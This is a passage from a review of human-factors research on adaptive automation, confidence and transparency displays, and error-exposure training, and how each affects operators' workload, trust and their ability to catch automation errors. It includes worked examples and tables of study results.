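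Combining triggers can reduce false activations. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, notes that some recent systems act only when performance has dropped and a separate indicator shows high workload. If both signals are as good as the one above and their errors are independent, the combination will activate falsely about twice in 100 periods. But it will catch an average of 6.4 of the 10 overloaded periods, so overloaded operators will go without help more often. Errors in real signals probably tend to occur together, which would make the reduction in false activations smaller.

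### One loop, with a false trigger

Suppose a system estimates a controller's workload from heart activity every ten seconds, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because single readings fluctuate, it averages each new reading with its previous score. If the score rises above 70, the automation takes over resolving conflicts between aircraft. If the score falls below 40, the controller resumes the task. The gap between the thresholds keeps small changes in the score from repeatedly switching the task between the controller and the automation.

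The traffic is ordinary, but the controller has just jumped up to catch a falling cup of coffee.

| Time (seconds) | New reading | Score | Who resolves conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 | Controller |
| 10 | 80 | 65 | Controller |
| 20 | 90 | 77.5 | Automation takes over |
| 30 | 40 | 58.8 | Automation |
| 40 | 30 | 44.4 | Automation |
| 50 | 30 | 37.2 | Controller takes over |

The task has switched between the controller and the automation twice in 30 seconds for no good reason. If two aircraft came into conflict at 45 seconds, the automation might have started to resolve the conflict and then returned it to the controller half-resolved. A controller who had not noticed the second switch would be waiting for the automation to finish.

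More smoothing would have prevented this. If each new reading had counted for a fifth of the score instead of half, the score would have peaked at 62.8, too low to trigger the system. But in a real overload, with readings of 90 from the start, the system would take 40 seconds to respond instead of 20. That is often too long for a driver, though an air traffic controller may be able to wait.

### Effects on workload and on failure response

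Johnson pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 that compared adaptive or adaptable automation with manual work or fixed automation. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between people. The last column converts g into the chance that a random person with adjustable automation would do better than a random person without it, assuming normally distributed scores. That chance would be 50 percent if there were no effect.

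| Outcome | g | 95 percent interval | Chance of a better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 64% |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others | 61% |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 60% |
| Safety and failure management | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 58% |

The largest effect is on workload, and nearly all the studies that measured it found lower ratings with adaptive automation. The smallest effect is on safety, the category closest to error handling. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the category combines how people responded to failures with their situation awareness scores, so better awareness alone could produce the effect. Awareness generally predicts performance only modestly, so it is a poor substitute for counting the failures that people caught.

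There is even less evidence about manual performance after people have used adaptive automation, since only two of the studies tested it. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

The exact figures deserve some caution because the article does not identify the 35 studies it pooled. All three intervals also extend 0.25 on either side of the estimate, which would be an odd coincidence if different numbers of studies measured each outcome. Johnson also reports that triggers based on the operator's state worked best and those based on performance worst, but gives no numbers for this ranking.

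A more basic problem is that adjustable automation may outperform manual work only because automation helps, and may outperform fixed automation only because an occasional change helps. To find out whether the trigger matters, an experimenter would have to give a second group the same number of changes, of the same length, at random times. The 1996 timetable result suggests that this group might do nearly as well.

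### The US Army's test of displays and handoffs

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used a model to forecast workload instead of relying on noisy body signals. Their 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, watched warning lights, answered radio calls, tracked a target and kept fuel tanks level at the same time. The researchers had modelled the workload of 192 combinations of these tasks, and the system used these values to show the load over the past ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead.

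When the modelled load rose above an upper threshold, the system picked the task whose automation would reduce the load most. When the load fell below a lower threshold, it picked a task to return to the aviator. With forced handoffs, the system made the change itself. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest the change and the aviator decided, which puts this condition between adaptive and adaptable automation. A transparent display showed the workload estimate and the thresholds, while an opaque one showed only the switches. Each aviator worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations of handoff and display.

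Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparency raised workload and that the best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handoffs. The table averages their published results for each display and each type of handoff. They reversed the signs of the task scores so that higher scores meant more workload. The table restores the original signs, so higher scores mean better performance. The last column shows which differences were significant after correction for multiple tests.

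| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Forced | Voluntary | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.4 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 60.8 | Neither |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | Display |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | 65.7 | 66.9 | Display |
| Radio score | 54.7 | 58.7 | 44.3 | 69.2 | Handoff |
| SAGAT comprehension | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.84 | Both |
| SAGAT projection | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | Display |
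| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 15% | 23% | 26% | 13% | Handoff |

These averages don't support the case against transparent displays. Rated workload was practically the same with both displays. The reported workload effect (p = 0.002) comes from a combination of ratings, body signals and task scores. Of these, only two task scores differed significantly between displays, and both were better with the transparent display.

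The report's summary also states that opaque displays improved comprehension and projection, but projection was far better with transparent ones. Mislabelled columns wouldn't explain this discrepancy, because swapping them would reverse the comprehension result. The transparent panel let aviators adjust how the system made decisions, so any benefit may have come partly from extra control.

The evidence for voluntary handoffs is stronger. Aviators scored much higher on the radio task and understood the situation better when they made the final decision about handoffs. Memory may explain part of the improvement in comprehension, because one question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and that is easier to answer for someone who pressed the switches. Perception scores were slightly lower with voluntary handoffs.

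The finding that voluntary handoffs increased trust is the most doubtful. Trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between any of the conditions. Vogl and colleagues inferred higher trust because aviators with voluntary handoffs looked less at tasks the automation was doing. They call this trust better calibrated, but the automation was set to perform at about 80 percent on most tasks, only a little better than a novice, so looking at it less could equally be complacency. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because it did not measure whether aviators caught the automation's errors.

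### Estimating states without asking

A system that adapts to the operator's state can't keep interrupting work with questionnaires. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) tried to infer all three states from what people already did during the task. Fifteen participants each docked a simulated spacecraft 12 times. They also responded to a light and, when they had time, called out distance and fuel readings. At the end of each run, they chose a voltage with help from an automated recommendation that was right three times in four.

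A slow choice of voltage should indicate low trust, a slow response to the light should indicate high workload, and frequent callouts should indicate good awareness. On average, all three relationships were in the expected direction, but they were weak. The measures accounted for 8 percent of the variation in trust ratings and 6 percent of the variation in awareness ratings. For a participant whose data had not been used to fit the model, they predicted both ratings about as well as guessing the average.

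When the model also had information about the task and the participant's background, its workload estimates for new participants fell within one point on a ten-point scale 75 percent of the time, up from 56 percent. Task information also improved its awareness predictions considerably, but adding background made them worse for new participants. With only 15 participants, one person's quirks can easily distort a model's predictions for other people.

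The model predicted questionnaire answers, including self-rated awareness, not how people handled errors. Kintz and colleagues did record how participants responded to errors. The recommendation was wrong 45 times, and participants followed it 10 of those times. A model that predicted when people follow wrong recommendations would be more useful to a designer than one that predicted the ratings, but 10 cases are too few to build it on.

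*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) went further and used estimated trust and workload to change a display. Online participants searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen, with advice from a robot that was right 70 percent of the time. Each search took 3 seconds in light armour, plus a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen, or 7 seconds in heavy armour regardless. The robot showed its recommendation alone (low transparency), with a danger reading (medium), or with a danger reading and seven thermal images (high).

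The model treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. It starts with a probability for each state and updates these probabilities after every decision. Agreement with the robot points to high trust, and a slow response points to high workload. The model then picks the display with the best expected result, given how much the designer values correct decisions over speed.

The model's estimate of trust is nearly a record of whether a person agrees with the robot. In the fitted model, people with high trust agree 98 percent of the time, and people with low trust disagree more than 99 percent of the time. If a person has an 87 percent probability of high trust, a single disagreement lowers it to about 13 percent, before the model allows for changes in trust between decisions. Published correlations between rated trust and the use of automation are much weaker than the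 model's link between trust and agreement, so the model probably tracks people's recent choices more than their attitudes.

The researchers fitted the model to 196 people and tested it on another 197. People made the best decisions but took the longest when transparency stayed high, and were faster but less accurate when it stayed low or medium. The adaptive displays fell between high and low transparency on both measures. They let a designer choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but none beat every fixed display on both.

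The task also shows why more information can matter more than the right amount of trust. Before a search, there was a 50 percent chance of gunmen. If the robot recommended light armour, the chance was 30 percent, so following the advice would take 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour would take 7. Someone who saw only the recommendation would therefore do best to always wear heavy armour. The advice to wear light armour would be worth following only if it was right more than 80 percent of the time, or if the thermal images confirmed it.

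### Relief, readiness and surprise

Relieving operators of work conflicts less with keeping them ready for automation errors if the two apply to different tasks. In Prinzel's flight simulation, the less confident participants monitored the gauges better than the confident ones after handing tracking over to automation. In the 1996 experiment, people monitored the engines better after doing that job by hand. A system could therefore take over tracking when the operator is busy and return the engine gauges when the workload is low. This doesn't help if the task that overloads the operator is also the one they must monitor.

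Adjustable automation can still reassign tasks at the wrong time. In the signalling study by Balfe and colleagues, workload was lowest with the most automation, but it also rose most at that level when a platform closed. A system that gave tasks back at low workload might have had signallers setting routes by hand just before the closure, then taken over just after it. The signallers would have been in better practice, but they would also have had to work out whether they or the automation were setting routes while their workload was rising.

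Operators can also fail to recognise a mode change until it is too late. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the autothrottle switched to its landing mode in what was in effect a false trigger based on a task event.

Letting operators choose avoids most such surprises but gives them another decision to make. Johnson recounts experiments in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the automation themselves. When their performance triggered the automation, people sometimes became more tired and anxious, perhaps because a takeover felt like a reprimand. People also seem to have some sense of when they need relief, since the aviators tested by Ranes and colleagues accepted more offers of automation when their workload was higher. It is less clear whether they can tell when they need practice, because fading attention gives them little sign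 that anything is wrong.

It is still unclear which measure should trigger a change in automation. In the first air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, rising trust was associated with slower responses, but in the second it was associated with catching more failures, so designers can't tell whether rising trust should trigger more automation or less. Workload is a better candidate, but it predicted misses in only one of the two experiments. Short manual periods on a fixed schedule require neither measure, and so far there is as much direct evidence that they help people catch automation failures as there is for any sensor-driven system.

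## Tests of displays, checking tools and training

Even without changing how work is divided between operators and automation, designers can change what operators see, how easily they can check the automation, and which errors they meet during training. In the expected-value rule for checking, displaying the automation's confidence should make the operator's estimate of p, the chance of an error, more accurate in each case. Showing the automation's reasoning should raise d, the chance that a check catches the error, and a tool that makes checking quicker should lower c, the time and effort a check takes.

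### Showing how confident the automation is

Confidence displays are meant to help operators adjust their trust in an aid from case to case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested one with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of its confidence.

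Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The display therefore seems to have helped pilots correct their responses as well as judge how far to trust the aid.

Later experiments with students found no such benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one in which 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. About half the students also saw its confidence rated as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. When the rating was "somewhat", they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, took longer and reported more workload. Overall, they did no better than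 students without the information.

The article suggests that the two experiments differed in what low confidence meant. Suppose there are two options and the operator has no time to check. If the advice is right with probability r, rejecting it instead of following it changes the chance of a correct decision by

(1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r.

| Experiment | Aid's confidence | Advice right | Change from rejecting it (percentage points) |
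|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | High | 89% | −78 |
| Icing | Low | 25% | +50 |
| Vehicles | High | 90% | −80 |
| Vehicles | Low | 60% | −20 |

Some of the pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy with that aid. The students could benefit only by using low confidence as a cue to check more carefully. The pilots' result also may not apply to better aids, because a designer who knew that low-confidence advice was usually wrong could make the aid recommend something else.

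Competing work is another possible explanation. The pilots were also flying an aircraft, whereas the students had one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision. Confidence information may help people more when they can't check everything, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* did not test this.

In a 2025 experiment with simulated ships, reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, half the participants saw confidence ratings beside an aid's advice on which way to turn to avoid a collision. The ratings did not improve performance either.

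Confidence displays also work only if the automation has some indication that it might be wrong. The autothrottle on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 acted on a false height reading as if it were true, so a confidence display might well have reassured the crew.

### Showing what the automation is doing and why

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows operators what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Its main purpose is to improve operators' awareness of the automation. The extra information could raise workload, but it might instead lower workload by saving operators from working these things out themselves.

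van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. Nine measured situation awareness, and their results were a mixture of improvements and no effect. Only two experiments found signs of higher workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other, extra text may have made the task feel more physically demanding. The clearest gains in performance came when people judged the automation's proposals or supervised automation that they could correct. Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task.

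*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays showed automatic activity next to the plant component concerned, and operators could also get spoken messages about it. They responded faster to plant upsets, detected more deviations and found the task less complex. Operators' ratings of their own awareness improved only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed, and these ratings may partly reflect confidence.

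In the third experiment, the automation started up the whole plant from cold by itself. Extra displays showed its current step, alerts, planned actions and history. The displays did not change awareness or workload, and the operators did no better at reaching the plant's goals. They detected fewer deviations and verified less of the plant's information. They may have spent time following the automation instead of watching the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending transparency from single components to automation that acts more like an independent agent.

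More recent evidence from professionals is fairly encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes this research, transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload. Navigators must interpret such information to catch an error, but interpreting it isn't the same as noticing that the system has chosen a dangerous course.

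### Better decisions without more errors caught

The vehicle experiment tested error detection more directly. Every student worked with two versions of the display. The simpler one showed how heavily the Recommender weighted speed, fuel use and avoiding detection. The fuller one also showed how the Recommender had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

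With the fuller display, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the Recommender more. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display contained the evidence they needed. For example, if the Recommender had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph of the Recommender's calculations.

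The experimenters statistically separated two effects of the fuller display. It made students better at telling right advice from wrong, and it made them more inclined to agree with any advice. Both effects led students to accept right advice more often, but the effects roughly cancelled out when the advice was wrong.

An invented example shows how overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, of which 25 are wrong:

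| | Simple display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 66 of 75 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 81 |

The fuller display is an improvement, since six more decisions are correct. But a designer can't tell from the last row alone whether people became better at catching the aid's errors.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with much the same vehicle task and found the same pattern. With fuller displays, participants on average accepted right advice more often and were more inclined to agree in general, but they did not reject wrong advice significantly more often. They also trusted the Recommender more, although it was no more reliable. Some extra trust may be reasonable, because people can get more use out of advice they understand.

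People may examine explanations closely only when they already expect errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment by Gegoff and others in which participants knew how reliable the aid was in each block of trials. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low but not when it was high. The article also cites an experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice. Persuasive evidence can do similar harm, as when dermatology physicians abandoned correct answers because an AI's sources seemed to support its wrong ones.

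Explaining the automation beforehand avoids adding to a busy screen. In the first experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 72 students learned before they started that the ship aid's advice was based on safety, efficiency and the rules for which ship gives way. They followed the advice more than participants in an earlier experiment had, and the ships kept farther apart. But the earlier aid had not used the give-way rules, so the advice differed as well as the explanation. Students may have followed the advice more because it now fitted the rules they had learned.

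A meta-analysis by Sargent and others, summarised in the same article, covered both normal operation and automation failures. It found that transparency made people working with automation considerably more accurate and somewhat faster, improved their awareness, and made them depend on the automation more. Greater dependence is useful when the automation is right, but these averages do not measure how many wrong recommendations people rejected. The Army's test of transparent displays and handoffs also did not measure how many automation errors aviators caught.

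### Checks that people choose to make

People who skim an explanation that is always on the screen might read it more carefully if they choose to open it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments with the vehicle task. An optional explanation is a checking tool because it lets people inspect the automation's work when they think it's worthwhile. It should improve their awareness when they need it, without adding to their workload the rest of the time.

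Participants opened the fuller display on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. But having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than always having either display. It raised reported workload in the first experiment but not in the second. In the second experiment, trust was higher with the choice than with the simple display alone.

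Low use limits how much an optional tool can help. If a tool reveals every error on the missions where people open it, and they open it on 41 percent of missions without knowing where the errors are, it will reveal 41 percent of the errors. Opening it mainly on missions they find difficult would reveal more only if the automation also erred more often on those missions.

The rule for checking also implies that people should check more when a mistake would have worse consequences. Participants stood to lose more of their bonus on missions marked high-risk, but they didn't open the fuller display more often on those missions than on others. In an earlier experiment with a similar task and the same kind of bonus, higher stakes led participants to check more and to reject wrong advice more often. The reason for the difference is unclear.

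Making checks optional can save time, even where it doesn't help people catch more errors. In another experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, participants who could choose whether to request information did so on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster than participants who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and were about as accurate.

Explanations are also limited as checks because they come from the same automation as the advice. In the vehicle task, when the Recommender failed to account for a condition, its explanation omitted that condition too, and participants had to find it on the map. Mumaw also wants cockpit displays to include broader checks on what is operationally reasonable. A check against independent data might catch more errors than a fuller explanation of the same calculation, though the vehicle experiments did not compare the two.

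### Practising with automation errors

Training that includes automation errors is meant to correct operators' trust before it affects their monitoring. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in 2008, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using the simulated life-support system described earlier. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the other half, whom the experimenters then told how well they had detected the faults.

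The 100-minute test contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last one.

| Error in the test | Students who had only a warning | Students who had practised with misses |
|---|---|---|
| First miss | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Second miss | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| False diagnosis | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

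Practice helped students do much better on the first miss and led them to look at more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14 without practice. By the second miss, the other students had nearly caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The main benefit of training was therefore that students could learn this lesson before an error mattered.

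This practice did not help with false diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60 percent of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, and 74 percent of all the students followed the false diagnosis. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had met false diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor more closely for faults that the aid might have missed.

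Students had evidently learned to distrust one function of the aid rather than the whole aid. Lee and See would call this high specificity, which is desirable if the other functions are reliable. It also means training has to cover each important kind of error. This is feasible for an aid that raises alarms and identifies faults, but much harder for a language model that can fail in many ways.

With only 11 or 12 students each, the groups were too small to show that practising with misses has no effect on whether students follow a false diagnosis. The training could have reduced the share who did so by up to about 35 percentage points without producing a clear difference. Still, the students checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly after practice, which supports the view that the benefit was specific to misses.

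Students who had checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly were more likely to catch the false one. Those who caught it had looked at an average of 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent among those who followed it. An instructor might therefore learn more from watching how trainees check diagnoses than from asking how much they trust the aid. This would not identify everyone at risk, because about a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it.

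### How long the benefit lasts

Reichenbach and colleagues note that between 20 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in three earlier experiments with this system. In their own experiment, students who met an early wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow a later one. This benefit looks less secure when divided by how long the aid had worked correctly before the later error:

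| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed it without an early error | Followed it after an early error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the shorter session. After about two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one student. This pattern doesn't prove that the benefit fades, because chance could easily produce it and students with an early error were still checking more readings at the end. But it is a good reason to test people again after longer periods of reliable work. The students in the 2008 experiment trained with the aid and were tested on the same day, so that experiment can't show whether the lesson would last for weeks.

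*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is fair if it means that training does not remove the problem, but training can reduce it, since meeting errors clearly helped in these experiments. Instructions alone have worked especially poorly. The students in both experiments had been warned to cross-check the aid, and even a course on AI did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan.

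The table compares the remedies by the state each was meant to change and by how well people then handled errors or plant upsets.

| Remedy | Evidence | State it was meant to change | What changed | Effect on detection or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | McGuirl and Sarter | Trust | Pilots estimated the aid's accuracy better | Fewer stalls and more reversals of a poor first response |
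| Confidence display | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Trust | No overall change in trust or workload | More wrong advice rejected at low confidence, but no overall gain |
| Fuller explanation of advice | Six experiments pooled by Tatasciore and colleagues | Awareness | Higher trust and lower workload | No significant increase in rejection of wrong advice |
| Displays for single plant components | Skraaning and Jamieson | Awareness | Lower workload, and higher rated awareness in one of two experiments | Faster responses and more plant deviations detected |
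| Displays for plant-wide automation | Skraaning and Jamieson | Awareness | No change in awareness or workload | Fewer plant deviations detected |
| Optional explanation | Tatasciore and colleagues | Awareness, with less added workload | Higher workload in one experiment and higher trust in the other | No gain in accuracy |
| Practice with missed faults | Bahner and colleagues | Trust in the aid's alarms | More monitoring; trust not reported | 18% overlooked the first miss, compared with 80%; no effect found on false diagnoses |
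| Early experience of a wrong diagnosis | Reichenbach and colleagues | Trust in the aid's diagnoses | Lower trust at first and more checking | 2 of 44 followed a later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of 44 |
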